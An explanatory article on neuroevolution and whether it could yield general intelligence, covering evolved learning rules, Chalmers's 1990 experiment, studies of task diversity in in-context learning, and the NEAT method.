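# Can simulated evolution of neural networks produce general intelligence?

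## How neural networks are evolved, and what would count as general intelligence

Neuroevolution builds artificial neural networks by variation and selection. A program generates many networks that differ at random, tests each one, lets the more successful ones reproduce with small inherited changes, and repeats the cycle for many generations. Researchers have worked on the method since the late 1980s, mostly to solve particular problems such as balancing a pole, steering a robot or playing a game. Natural selection produced animal brains, including the human brain, without a designer, and some researchers have hoped that a simulation with the right conditions might do the same. Whether it could is an open question. The answer depends on what the simulated environment rewards, what evolves there, and whether the result still works when conditions change.

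Most neural networks in use today are trained by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each connection would alter the network's error, then shifts all the connections slightly to reduce it. Neuroevolution skips this calculation and needs only a way to tell which networks did better. The first textbook on it, *Neuroevolution* by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, came out only in 2025. Miikkulainen (2025), in *neuroevolution book*, describes it as a review of decades of work on building agents by population-based search.

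### The network as a policy

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects the next. A neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum.

A standard test problem shows how such a network can control behaviour. In BipedalWalkerHardcore, which Risi and colleagues use in the chapter *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a simulated two-legged robot has to cross randomly generated terrain within a time limit and without falling. At every moment the robot's sensors supply 24 numbers, among them ten distance readings and the angles of its joints. The network has to return four numbers, the turning forces of the four motors. With two layers of neurons in between, the whole computation is

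h₁ = f(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = f(W₂h₁ + b₂), y = f(W₃h₂ + b₃),

where x stands for the sensor readings, y for the motor forces, the W's for the weights and the b's for the biases. The network is a policy, a mapping from what an agent senses to what it does. If each of the two middle layers had 40 neurons (an arbitrary size), the weights and biases would come to 2,804 numbers, and a different list of 2,804 numbers would make the robot walk, or fall, differently. Many evolved networks also have recurrent connections, which loop back to earlier neurons. These keep a trace of past inputs, so that what the agent does can depend on what has already happened to it.

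### The evolutionary loop

The list of numbers is the network's genome. In the simple procedure that Risi and colleagues describe in the textbook's *Introduction*, the program starts with 100 random genomes.

It then evaluates each genome by building a network from it, putting the network in control of the agent, running the simulation from start to finish, and scoring the run with a fitness function. For the walker, the score is mainly the distance covered, with a small deduction for effort. Luck can distort the scores, because a poor walker on easy ground can beat a good one on hard ground. Risi and colleagues therefore scored each network by its average over 16 random terrains, which took 16 times as much simulation as using one. The final policy then averaged more than 300 points over 100 further terrains, the threshold for solving the task. When they scored networks on single runs, the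 best one reached only about 220 to 230.

The next step is selection, in which the program keeps the 20 best genomes and deletes the other 80. *The Basics*, another chapter of the textbook, describes several gentler schemes. In tournament selection, the program draws a small group of genomes at random and lets the best one reproduce. In roulette-wheel selection, every genome has some chance of reproducing, and the chance increases with fitness.

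The program refills the 80 places by combining and altering the survivors. Crossover builds a new genome by taking each weight at random from one parent or the other, which may combine the strengths of both. Mutation then changes some weights at random, introducing values that neither parent had. Once the population is back at 100, the next generation begins. The loop ends when a genome reaches the required score or the allotted generations run out.

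Evolution strategies, a family of methods common in recent work, use a single genome θ. The program makes many randomly altered copies of it, scores them all, and moves θ towards the alterations that did well and away from those that did badly. The new genome is roughly θ + α·ΣFᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is the random change in copy i, Fᵢ is that copy's fitness and α sets the size of the step. This method also uses information from the copies that did badly, which truncation to the best 20 discards.

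### Fitness landscapes and selection pressure

If a genome had only two weights, one could draw every possible genome as a point on a map, with its fitness as the height of the ground there. This map is called a fitness landscape. Real genomes need thousands of dimensions, but the picture still helps explain how they evolve. Mutation produces points near the parents and selection keeps the higher ones, so the population moves uphill.

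Evolution may get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score even though better solutions exist elsewhere. For example, if a simulated walker shuffles forward with its legs braced, mutations that lift a foot make it fall, so they disappear, even if striding would eventually carry it much farther. A population has some protection against this, because its members can be near several different optima at once and crossover can make large jumps between them. But a larger population alone may not help with deceptive problems, where higher scores lead steadily away from the best solution.

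How much protection the population offers depends on selection pressure, which is how strongly differences in fitness affect the number of offspring. Keeping only the top fifth creates strong pressure, so the population improves quickly but soon consists of near-copies, and crossover then has nothing new to combine. One remedy is to divide the 100 genomes into five groups of similar ones and keep the best four in each, so that an unusual design at first competes only with similar designs.

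In the chapter *Open-ended Neuroevolution*, Risi and colleagues contrast this practice with nature, where populations are very large, selection is often weak and many mutations have no effect on fitness. They think strong selection suits well-defined engineering problems but works less well when agents must be general, meaning able to cope with changing conditions and several tasks. Their argument is plausible but rests largely on the comparison with biology, and they only propose the large-population runs that could test it.

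### Weights, wiring and learning rules

Evolution can set the weights of a network whose layout a person chose, but it can also set the layout itself. The best-known method for this is NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. It starts with networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Mutations can then insert a neuron into an existing connection or add a connection between existing neurons. Each addition gets a permanent number, so that crossover can line up the matching parts of two parents with different layouts.

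Either way, the agent may go through life with the weights it was born with. A third possibility is to evolve a learning rule, a formula that changes the weights while the agent is alive. A simple family of rules for the connection between two neurons is

Δw = a + b·x + c·y + d·x·y,

where x and y are the activities of the two neurons and Δw is the change in the weight. Setting d to a positive value and the rest to zero gives the Hebbian rule: connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger. The genome holds the coefficients, and, as *Neuroevolutionary optimization* (2010) puts the matter, different coefficients amount to different rules. That review also points out why this is harder than evolving weights or wiring: a learning rule is a process in time, and the genome has to encode how the network will change. Many later experiments add a modulatory signal, such as a reward,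 that switches the changes on or off. *Born to Learn* (2017), a survey of networks of this kind, also covers some in which evolved inputs supply the network with its own error signal, so that the agent in effect brings its teacher with it.

Evolving a learning rule creates two nested processes, slow change across generations and fast learning within each lifetime. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes the same nesting in animals, where the slower process makes the faster one more efficient. What individuals learn can in turn alter which genomes selection favours (the Baldwin effect).

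### Scores and survival

A fitness function specifies what the experimenter wants to reward, such as distance, points or correct answers, and the population evolves ways of producing it. Animals evolve without any such instruction, and an ecological simulation imitates this. The program contains a world with food, space and other agents, and an individual reproduces if it survives and gathers enough resources. Nobody ranks the population, so fitness is only a description, after the event, of which individuals left offspring.

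The experimenter still influences selection in such a world by deciding how much energy a step uses, how food grows back, and what an agent can sense. This influence is indirect, and the selection pressure can shift as the population changes the world it lives in. The experimenter doesn't need to write down a score for intelligence, which nobody knows how to do, but there is also no guarantee that selection will favor intelligence. Agents that drift slowly and eat whatever is nearest will spread through the population if they leave more descendants than agents that think.

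### Two tests of generality

Claims about evolved intelligence are easier to judge when generality means something that one can measure. Two tests will do for this purpose.

The first is performance on held-out tasks, which the experimenter never uses for selection. The idea comes from machine learning, where a program learns from a training set and its developers judge it on a separate test set. *How evolution learns to generalise* applies this comparison to biology, with past environments as the training set and new environments as the test set. It argues that natural selection cannot look ahead, but a population can still do well in new environments if it has picked up regularities that they share with past ones.

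The walker's performance on the 100 further terrains passes a weak form of this test. Those terrains were new, but they came from the same generator as the terrains used to select the walker, and the result doesn't show how it would do on ice or at opening a door. A held-out score therefore means little unless we know how much the held-out tasks differ from the tasks used for selection.

The second test is learning a new task within a lifetime. The experimenter gives an evolved individual an unfamiliar task, without changing its genome, and tracks its success over time. The individual passes if its success rate starts near chance and climbs, and fails if it stays there. The animal version of this test goes back to Harry Harlow's experiments of the 1940s, in which monkeys had to learn which object to choose in each of a series of new sets. After many sets, they could do it from a single trial.

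Miconi (2021), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, ran both tests at once. In every trial, a network received two signals in succession, each 0 or 1, answered 0 or 1, and then received feedback on whether it was right. There are 16 possible rules for such a task. Miconi held out the hardest, "answer whether the two signals were the same", and its opposite, because a network that had evolved to solve the opposite could pass by reversing its answers. That left 14 tasks for evolution. The networks had 70 neurons, and the genome gave each connection an inborn weight and a number setting how much experience could change that weight. In each of 1,000 generations, 1,000 networks performed one randomly drawn task for 400 trials.

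Before evolution, the networks hardly improved over the 400 trials of the held-out task. After evolution, they began near chance and learned it from the right-or-wrong signal alone. When Miconi repeated the experiment with the changes to connections switched off, the networks learned neither the held-out task nor the other 14. The result is clear but small, because the new task belonged to the same family of 16 as the old ones and had the same signals, timing and two answers.

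Miconi ran the control because recurrent networks can adjust to experience with fixed weights, by carrying information in their ongoing activity, and he could not rule that out beforehand. Such adjustment counts as "learning" under the second test, which concerns behaviour, so a network can pass without changing its weights.

Neither complex behaviour nor a high score is enough to show general intelligence. Risi and colleagues describe simulated hyenas that evolved to coordinate an attack and steal a kill from a lion, but this behaviour could be useless against any other opponent. *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers* compares two classes of evolved network, one of which had connections that changed during life. The two classes did about equally well on both tasks in the study, but the networks with changeable connections did significantly better when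 the link between sensing and moving had to be relearned after evolution had ended.

There is no agreed threshold at which generality becomes general intelligence. Both tests measure a degree of generality over some range of tasks, and the term "general intelligence" ordinarily implies a very wide range. A person, for example, can learn to cook, read a map and play an unfamiliar card game with the same brain. To count as generally intelligent, an evolved network would have to pass both tests on tasks that differ from those in its evolutionary past about as much as cooking, map reading and card games differ from one another.

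### When learning pays

Learning has a drawback, because an animal that is still finding out what to eat is not yet eating well. Selection favours learners when the benefit of learning outweighs this drawback, as a small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows.

Suppose there are K equally likely environments, each with its own right behaviour, and every individual spends its whole life in one of them. An individual with one fixed behaviour succeeds in only one environment, so its average score is 1/K. A learner can succeed in any of them but scores nothing during the share c of its life that it spends learning, so its average score is 1 − c. If c is 0.6, the learner averages 0.4, which is less than the fixed individual's 0.5 when there are two environments but more than its 0.33 when there are three. The learner has the higher average whenever K is greater than 1/(1 − c).

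Lifespan matters as much as the variety of environments. If learning takes 60 days, c is 0.6 for an individual that lives 100 days and 0.2 for one that lives 300, and the longer-lived learner already wins at K = 2. An individual that lives 50 days does not benefit from learning, however many environments there are. The calculation favors the learner in one respect, because it holds c constant as K grows, while in practice more possibilities usually take longer to tell apart.

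Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out a more realistic version. Their agent chooses T times between two levers. One always pays 0. The other pays an amount that varies from pull to pull around an average μ, which is fixed for life but differs between lives, with −1 as its typical value. The second lever is thus usually the worse one, and only by trying it can the agent discover that it has been born into one of the exceptions. If it spends its first n pulls on trying, it should choose n to maximise

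−n + E[(T − n) · μ · p(μ̂ > 0)],

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after those pulls. The first term is the expected cost of exploring, and the second is what the agent can expect to earn afterwards, if the estimate tells it to stay with the uncertain lever. The best n turns out to be zero in two situations: when lives differ so little that the second lever is hardly ever worth having, and when the payments are so noisy that a lifetime is too short to learn from them. Between exploring and not exploring there is a sharp boundary, and longer lives move it in favour of learning.

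Lange and Sprekeler trained networks on the problem, and the networks behaved as the theory predicts. Because the training used gradient descent, the result concerns which strategy does best under given conditions and does not show that evolution would find it. Close to the boundary, on the side where learning was the better strategy, they trained 1,000 networks from different starting points. The networks split into two groups, one that learned and one that never tried the uncertain lever. Fixed behaviour was a local optimum, which suggests that an evolving population could settle there even though learners would do better.

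In Miconi's experiment, only the last 100 of the 400 trials counted towards fitness, so a network could fail throughout the first 300 without penalty. In terms of the illustration, c was close to zero, and the design almost guaranteed that learning would improve fitness. An ecological simulation has no such penalty-free period, because an agent that does not learn to feed itself in time dies.

### Why selection does not favour generality as such

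The illustration leaves out a third kind of individual, the switcher. If the same three environments recur every generation, a network could store the right behaviour for each, recognise which environment it is in, and switch to the matching behaviour. If recognition takes a fraction r of its life, it scores 1 − r. Recognition never takes longer than learning, because any experience from which a learner could work out the right behaviour also identifies the environment. With r = 0.1 the switcher scores 0.9, and the general learner, which still scores 0.4, dies out.

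In a fourth environment, the learner would outperform the switcher, because the learner would still score 0.4 while the switcher would have nothing stored for that environment and fail. But the fourth environment did not occur during selection, so it had no effect on which networks reproduced. Adding environments to the list does not by itself change this, but having some lives fall in unprecedented environments would. If a share n of all lives did, the switcher's average score would drop to 0.9 × (1 − n), and the learner would overtake it once n passed about 0.56. A network that switched in familiar environments and learned in new ones would do better than either, and is perhaps a more realistic picture of an animal.

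General learners may also evolve because they are easier to build. *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* (Tonelli and Mouret, 2013) simulated an animal in a box with four lights and four levers. The animal had to learn from reward and punishment which lever went with each light. Each light could go with any of the four levers, so there were 4⁴ = 256 possible sets of associations. The fitness function covered only a few of these sets, and each network got 90 learning episodes per set. Tonelli and Mouret then measured how many of the 256 sets the networks with perfect fitness could learn.

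Perfect networks differed widely on this measure, depending in large part on how the genome described them. When the genome listed every connection separately, general learning ability rose with the number of sets in the fitness function, but it took at least six sets to reach the level that another encoding reached with two. That encoding described whole groups of identical neurons at once, so the wiring that let the network learn about one light tended to appear for all four. Because of this short description, networks selected for success on two sets also became competent on many of the others.

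So generality can evolve without selection for it, if the general solution is simpler to specify than a collection of special ones. How far this extends is uncertain. In the box, only one light was on at a time and reward came immediately, and Tonelli and Mouret lacked the computing time to try anything larger. They expected that for harder problems, the number of test cases a fitness function needs would grow exponentially with the number of inputs and outputs, and they doubted that adding cases alone could ever produce networks like those of animals.

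## Chalmers's 1990 experiment: evolving a learning rule on few tasks and on many

Tonelli and Mouret's box was a late version of an older experiment. In *The Evolution of Learning* (1990), David Chalmers, who later became known as a philosopher of mind, asked whether selection could produce a learning rule in networks that initially could not learn. He also asked how many tasks selection would have to use before the rule worked on other tasks. Other researchers were already evolving the weights or wiring of networks, but they wrote the learning rules by hand. Orchard and Wang, in *The Evolution of a Generalized Neural Learning Rule*, call his experiment the earliest they know of in which the rule itself evolved.

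### The networks, the genome and the tasks

The networks were very simple, each with two to seven inputs connected directly to a single output neuron that gave a value between 0 and 1. The starting weights were random numbers between −1 and 1, and the genome had no influence on them. A network could therefore inherit only a procedure for changing its weights, not the solution to a task.

That procedure was one formula, the same for every connection, and it used only what was available at the connection: the activity a of the input, the output o, the correct answer t, which a teacher supplied, and the current weight w. The change in the weight was a weighted sum of these four quantities and their six products:

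Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot).

The genome consisted of 35 bits, five for the scale k₀ and three for each of the ten coefficients.

Chalmers prepared thirty tasks in which the network had to answer 0 or 1 to patterns of zeros and ones. One task was to detect whether the fifth input was on, and another was to recognise one particular pattern among twelve. All thirty were linearly separable, meaning that comparing some weighted sum of the inputs with a cutoff always gives the right answer. A network with a single layer of weights can represent only tasks of this kind.

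To score a rule on a task, the program created a network with fresh random weights and went through the task's examples ten times, applying the rule after every example. It then measured the network's average error on the same examples, subtracted it from 1 and multiplied by 100. The rule's fitness was its mean score over all the tasks in the run, typically 20 of the 30. A rule that produced no learning scored about 50. A perfect score was impossible in ten passes, and even the best rule known beforehand scored about 98.

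### From 35 bits to the delta rule

That rule was the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published in 1960. Chalmers shows how his encoding expresses it:

11011 000 000 000 000 000 000 000 010 110 000

The first five bits give k₀. The leading 1 makes it positive. The other four, 1011, are the binary form of 11, and the encoding turns a number j into 2^(j−9), so k₀ = 2² = 4. In each group of three, the first bit is again the sign (0 for negative), and the other two form a number j from 0 to 3, which stands for 2^(j−1), or for zero if j is 0. The first seven groups are all zeros, so k₁ to k₇ drop out. The eighth group, 010, has a negative sign and j = 2, so k₈ = −2. The ninth, 110, differs only in its sign, so k₉ = 2, and k₁₀ is zero. What remains of the formula is

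Δw = 4(−2ao + 2at) = 8a(t − o).

The difference t − o is the error, which is positive if the output was too low and negative if it was too high. Each weight changes in proportion to the error and to the activity of its input. An input that was off contributed nothing to the error, so its weight doesn't change.

Suppose the first of two inputs is on, the second is off, and the correct answer is 1. The weights are 0.5 and −0.3, and the bias is −0.9. The sum is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, which the output neuron converts to 0.40, so the error is 0.60. The first weight rises by 8 × 1 × 0.60 = 4.8, and so does the bias, which acts like the weight of an input that is always on. The second weight doesn't change. If the same pattern comes up again, the sum is 5.3 + 3.9 = 9.2 and the output is 0.9999.

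### What evolved on twenty tasks

Each run had a population of 40 genomes and lasted 1,000 generations. The random starting rules scored between 40 and 60. In ten runs with different random seeds, the best final rules scored between 79.2 and 98.3, with a mean of 92.3.

The delta rule evolved in two of the ten runs, and Chalmers estimated that it evolved in perhaps a fifth of all runs with similar settings. One version had a learning rate (the number in front of the formula, 8 in the example above) of 4 and scored 98.0. The other had a rate of 1, which was too low for the network to learn fully in ten passes, and scored 89.6. Two more runs produced close variants, 8(a − 0.5)(t − o) and 4(a − 0.25)(t − o), which scored 98.3 and 97.6. These variants also change the weights of inputs that are off, in the opposite direction to the weights of inputs that are on.

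Three of the other runs arrived at the same six-term rule, which scored between 92.9 and 94.3. For an active input, this rule raises the weight whenever the correct answer is 1 and lowers it whenever the correct answer is 0, even if the output is already right, so the weights never settle. The rule looks like a local optimum. The encoding could express the delta rule, which would have scored higher, but the populations had not reached it after 1,000 generations.

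### Few tasks and many

Any of these rules might have worked well only on the 20 tasks used to select it, so Chalmers tested each one on the ten tasks left out of its run. They averaged 91.9 on those tasks, almost the same as the 92.3 on the tasks used for selection.

He then varied the number of tasks in the fitness function from 1 to 20, with ten runs for each number he tried, and tested the best rule from each run on ten held-out tasks. Fitness on the selection tasks stayed near 90 regardless of their number, but performance on the held-out tasks depended on it. Rules that evolved on a single task scored 89.7 on that task and 53 on the held-out tasks, barely above chance. Between one and nine tasks, the held-out score was above chance but clearly below the score on the selection tasks. At about ten tasks, the gap almost closed.

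A rule for changing weights can be suited to just one task, even when every network begins with random weights. Under the hypothetical rule Δw = −a, for example, every active input loses weight on every example, whatever the teacher's answer, until the network outputs 0 to everything. On the task with one special pattern among twelve, this is right eleven times out of twelve and scores about 92. On another of the printed tasks, where eight of the twelve answers are 1, it scores 33. The weights change during the network's life, but the genome determines where they end up. Chalmers similarly described what evolved on a single task as the development of an innate capacity, and contrasted it with the general learner, which starts as a blank slate. He added many caveats about applying this to animals, whose genomes also specify a good deal of initial structure.

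### What the encoding and the tasks gave away

The most obvious objection is that the encoding already contained the answer. Chalmers raised it himself and conceded that the presence of the delta rule was "not entirely coincidental". Allowing for every learning rate and for the two ways of writing zero, 23,040 of the 2³⁵ possible genomes express the delta rule, or about one in 1.5 million. A run examined at most 40 × 1,000 = 40,000 genomes. A random search of that size would find the delta rule in about one run in 37, while evolution found it in about one in five. So selection helped, but Chalmers had done most of the search beforehand by choosing which four quantities the rule could use and how it could combine them. He saw that this would not carry over to harder cases. To evolve backpropagation, which extends the delta rule to networks with several layers, he would have needed either a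 very complex encoding or one rigged to contain it.

Thirty years later, in *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) evolved whole learning programs from basic mathematical operations. In one experiment, each task was to imitate a "teacher" network with two layers of random weights. With one teacher in the fitness function, evolution produced a program that contained the teacher's formula, with its weights written in as constants. With up to 100 teachers, each with different weights, evolution produced code that learned the weights by backpropagation. Chalmers had observed the same switch from stored answers to learning, but backpropagation is a much more powerful learning method than the one his experiment produced. The result doesn't fully answer the objection, because Real and colleagues had restricted this search to the operations that such networks need and had fixed the program's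 length in advance.

They lifted both restrictions in a larger search, which began with empty programs and made 58 operations available for the part that learns. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of object in small photographs. They used 36 pairs of kinds for selection and held out 9. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program did better on the held-out pairs than a hand-designed two-layer network. So evolution can find a good learning method without a formula prepared for it, but this search took a lot of computation. It ran as 10,000 parallel processes, and Real and colleagues note that in a space like theirs, good programs for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10¹².

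The second objection is that the experiment doesn't show that the evolved learning rule is general. All thirty of Chalmers's tasks were linearly separable and had yes-or-no answers, and in all of them a teacher supplied the correct answer after every example. One short rule solves every task of this kind, and the held-out tasks were of the same kind. Chalmers also scored the networks on the examples they had just trained on, so the experiment didn't test whether they could classify new patterns. The result passes the held-out test only in the weak sense in which the walker passed it.

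Orchard and Wang evolved a learning rule that worked without a teacher. Their simulated animals searched for food in a square arena, and each had a sensory defect: for its whole life, food appeared to lie at a fixed angle from its true direction. The learning rule was itself a small network with evolved weights, and it adjusted the connections of the animal's brain. Fitness was mainly the average amount of food collected over 32 lives with different angles. Animals without a learning rule became experts at a few angles but found little food at about half of the angles tested. Those with the evolved rule coped with all of them. They also kept feeding when the angle changed every 1,000 steps during a life of 25,000 steps, although they had evolved with lives of only 3,000 steps and a constant angle. A simpler Hebbian rule scored slightly higher during evolution but stalled after about 13,000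 steps of the longer test. The experiment covered only one kind of sensory error in one arena, but the animals did handle a change that they had never been selected to handle.

### When inborn answers are possible

A third limitation is that the genome could not store starting weights, so learners never had to compete with fixed-behaviour individuals, which do better when there are few environments. Hoke (2017) added that competition in *Nurturing as Safe Exploration Promotes the Evolution of Generalized Supervised Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Oklahoma. The thesis used Chalmers's thirty tasks and his encoding, with 30 runs for each number of tasks from 1 to 20.

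Hoke first repeated the original design and confirmed that rules evolved on more tasks do better on held-out ones (a correlation of 0.56). The test was for a linear trend, so it supports the rise but doesn't show whether there is a threshold at ten tasks. Hoke then let the genome also hold a separate set of starting weights for every task in the fitness function, and the program gave each network the right set. This corresponds to a switcher, as in the earlier illustration, that never has to work out which environment it is in.

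Even so, as the number of tasks grew, the inborn weights became worse and the learning rules became better on held-out tasks. This is partly because evolution had to search over more bits to find good inborn weights. The thirty tasks need an average of 5.2 weights each, at three bits per weight, so inborn answers to 20 tasks take about 312 bits, while a learning rule that serves all of them takes 35. A population of 40 could not tune 312 bits in 1,000 generations. In principle, the inborn answers could have been as good as the learned ones, which suggests that learning did better because it was easier to find. A larger population or a longer run might give a different result.

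Hoke also varied when mistakes counted. Chalmers had scored only the finished network, which Hoke compares to a parent protecting its young while they learn. Hoke's alternative also scored performance during the ten passes. When networks could not have inborn weights, this made no significant difference to how well they eventually did on held-out tasks. When they could, inborn weights gave them another way to avoid early mistakes, and the populations scored only at the end evolved significantly better general learning rules.

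### Thousands of tasks: learning with fixed weights

Most later experiments on task diversity used gradient descent, so, like Lange and Sprekeler's, they do not show what evolution would produce. Many of them use the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A trained transformer can take in a long series of examples at once and learn a new task from them while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning.

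Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels in a fixed random way and reassigned the ten labels. Transformers trained on few tasks memorised them and got no better as they saw more examples. With more tasks, they behaved like the switcher, although nobody had designed them to. They used the examples to recognise which known task they were facing, but this did not help them with new tasks. With at least 8,192 (2¹³) tasks and a large enough network, they learned new tasks from the examples.

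The general learners also worked, to a degree, on other collections of images. After training on digits alone and seeing 99 labelled examples, a network classified the next picture correctly 62% of the time for items of clothing and 19% of the time for colour photographs, where guessing would give 10%. Kirsch and colleagues also found that success depended more on how much the network could hold in working memory than on how many weights it had. Training on a large, even spread of tasks could stall for some 35,000 steps, because there was nothing easy to memorise first. When one way of assigning the labels came up more often than the rest, training did not stall, and the network became a general learner after first memorising.

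Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose tasks for which they could calculate the best possible strategy. Each task was a hidden list w of eight numbers. The network saw up to 16 examples, each consisting of an input x and the value y = w·x plus some noise, and had to predict the next y. Training used a fixed set of M such lists. The strategy that does best on those M tasks is to keep all of them in memory and average them, giving list i a weight proportional to

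exp(−Σ(y − wᵢ·x)² / 2σ²),

where the sum runs over the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. Lists that fit the examples badly soon stop counting. For tasks outside the set, the best strategy is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates w from the examples without assuming that it is on any list.

With up to about 2⁶ tasks, the networks behaved like the first strategy and failed on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they moved towards ridge regression, and the effect of further training reversed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). With fewer tasks than that, more training on the same tasks tied the network more closely to them, while with more tasks it made the network better at new ones. The memorising strategy would still have given a lower error on the training tasks, and the networks that became general learners did so because they failed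 to find it.

The number of tasks needed depends on the system, so none of these counts can be carried over to evolution. Ten yes-or-no tasks were enough for a 35-bit genome that had no room for a list of answers, while a transformer has room for thousands. Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold rose with more layers, wider layers or more unknowns in each task, and fell when they penalised large weights during training. This agrees with the finding about compact encodings in the box with lights and levers, that the less a system can store, the sooner learning works better than storing answers. By this reasoning, a genome large enough to build an animal's brain might need far more tasks than Chalmers's did.

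### How different the tasks are

A thousand nearly identical tasks offer little variety. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) separated the number of tasks from how much they differ. Each task was again a hidden list of numbers, now ten long, which they treated as a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed direction and tested them on all the rest.

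When the angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well within the training region and worse outside it. Above that, they did equally well everywhere, including on tasks nearly opposite to the centre of the region. With noisy examples, the threshold was about 135 degrees. Networks given too few tasks still memorised them, however different the tasks were.

In ten dimensions, the region within 120 degrees of a given direction contains about 94% of all directions, and the region within 135 degrees contains over 99%. So full generality appeared only when the training tasks covered nearly the whole space. Some generality appeared with a much smaller region, since networks trained within 45 degrees, which is less than 1% of all directions, did better outside their region than the ideal strategy for that region would have done. All the tasks, including those outside the training region,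 were linear.

The switch from memorising to general learning also occurs in other settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it for regression and for predicting draws of balls from urns, and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that it persists when the training tasks share a structure. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests that variety may also speed up training because networks first learn what the tasks have in common and then learn the differences quickly.

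There is similar evidence for learning rules that act on rewards. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) reports that evolution found better algorithms when it tested them in more environments. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had a program search for environments in which the current rule fell furthest short. They trained the rule only in simple grid worlds, but it did much better on Atari video games than an earlier learned rule. Atari games differ from grid worlds more than one linear task differs from another, so this result shows broader generalization than the regression results do.

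The newest paper, *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), analyses a mathematical model in which documents come from a mixture of topics, and the number of topics represents task diversity. Above a threshold, the general solution appears first, but the specialised solution eventually replaces it. The more topics there are, the longer this takes. Raventós and colleagues saw no such replacement above their threshold, even when they trained small networks four times as long, but their runs may still have been too short to show it. If evolving populations behave in the same way, continued selection on a fixed set of tasks could undo the generality it had produced, and the most general learners would appear before the end of a run.

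## From pole balancing to language models: evolution on a fixed task

Chalmers scored each learning rule on up to 20 tasks. Most neuroevolution researchers have aimed only for a network that does one task well. Over the past quarter of a century, their networks have grown from a few neurons to billions of weights, and the tasks have gone from balancing poles to playing video games and solving arithmetic puzzles. For much of that time, the main doubt was whether evolution could handle large networks at all. That doubt has weakened, so researchers can now ask whether evolved networks stayed narrow because of the search method or because of the tasks.

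### NEAT and the two poles

The standard test around 2000 used a simulated cart on a track 4.8 metres long. Two poles, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres, stand on hinges on the cart, and every 0.02 seconds the network sets how hard the cart is pushed to the left or right. In the easier version, the network receives the positions and speeds of the cart and both poles. In the harder version, it receives only the positions, so it needs some memory to estimate the speeds.

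Researchers disagreed about whether evolving the wiring helped here. Cellular Encoding, which evolved the wiring, had solved the harder version. Enforced Subpopulations (ESP) then solved it five times faster with fixed wiring, restarting with a different number of neurons whenever it got stuck. In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, Stanley and Miikkulainen argued that evolving the wiring does help, provided the method can sensibly combine networks with different wiring, protect new structure and start with small networks. NEAT was their attempt to do all three.

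Crossover is difficult because the same network can have many descriptions. If three middle neurons do jobs A, B and C, the network works equally well with them in any of the six possible orders. But a cross between [A, B, C] and [C, B, A] can produce [C, B, C], which has no neuron for job A. NEAT avoids this with the permanent numbers mentioned earlier, which Stanley and Miikkulainen call historical markings. For example, if one mutation adds a connection numbered 7 and the next inserts a neuron, the neuron's two connections get the numbers 8 and 9. All descendants keep these numbers. When both parents have a gene with the same number, the offspring inherits one of the two at random. It inherits unmatched genes only from the fitter parent.

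New structure also needs protection, because it usually lowers fitness until later mutations have tuned its weights. When NEAT inserts a neuron into a connection, it gives the incoming half a weight of 1 and the outgoing half the old weight, so the network behaves almost as before. It also divides the population into species by measuring how far apart two genomes are:

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W.

E is the number of unmatched genes that are newer than any gene in the other genome, and D is the number of remaining unmatched genes. N is the size of the larger genome, W is the average difference between the weights of matching genes, and the c's set the importance of each term. Genomes closer than a threshold distance belong to the same species, and each individual's fitness is divided by the number of members in its species.

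Suppose a species of 50 networks scores 100 per network, and a new species of five scores 60 per network. Dividing each score by the size of the species leaves 2 points per network in the large species and 12 in the small one, for totals of 100 and 60. Each species gets offspring in proportion to its total, so the new one gets 37.5% of them and has time to improve, even though it makes up only 9% of the population and its networks score lower.

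Finally, starting with small networks shortens the search. Other systems began with random wiring, so they had to search the weights of many connections that had never proved useful.

On the easier version of the task, NEAT needed to test 3,600 networks on average. ESP needed 3,800, not a significant difference, and a conventional method with fixed wiring needed 80,000. On the harder version, the averages were 33,184 for NEAT, 169,466 for ESP and 840,000 for Cellular Encoding. ESP had to restart about four times per solution, while NEAT never did. Stanley and Miikkulainen then removed parts of NEAT one at a time and repeated the easier task. When networks started with ten middle neurons and could not grow, 80% of runs failed. Without species, 25% failed. Without crossover, every run still succeeded, but NEAT needed 5,557 tests instead of 3,600.

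A solution to the harder version also had to keep the poles up from at least 200 of 625 other starting positions. NEAT's solutions succeeded from 286 on average, ESP's from 289 and Cellular Encoding's from 300, and the differences were not significant. NEAT therefore needed 25 times fewer evaluations than Cellular Encoding, but its solutions did not generalize better. The test was also mild, because it used the same cart and poles and the program used the results to decide when to stop.

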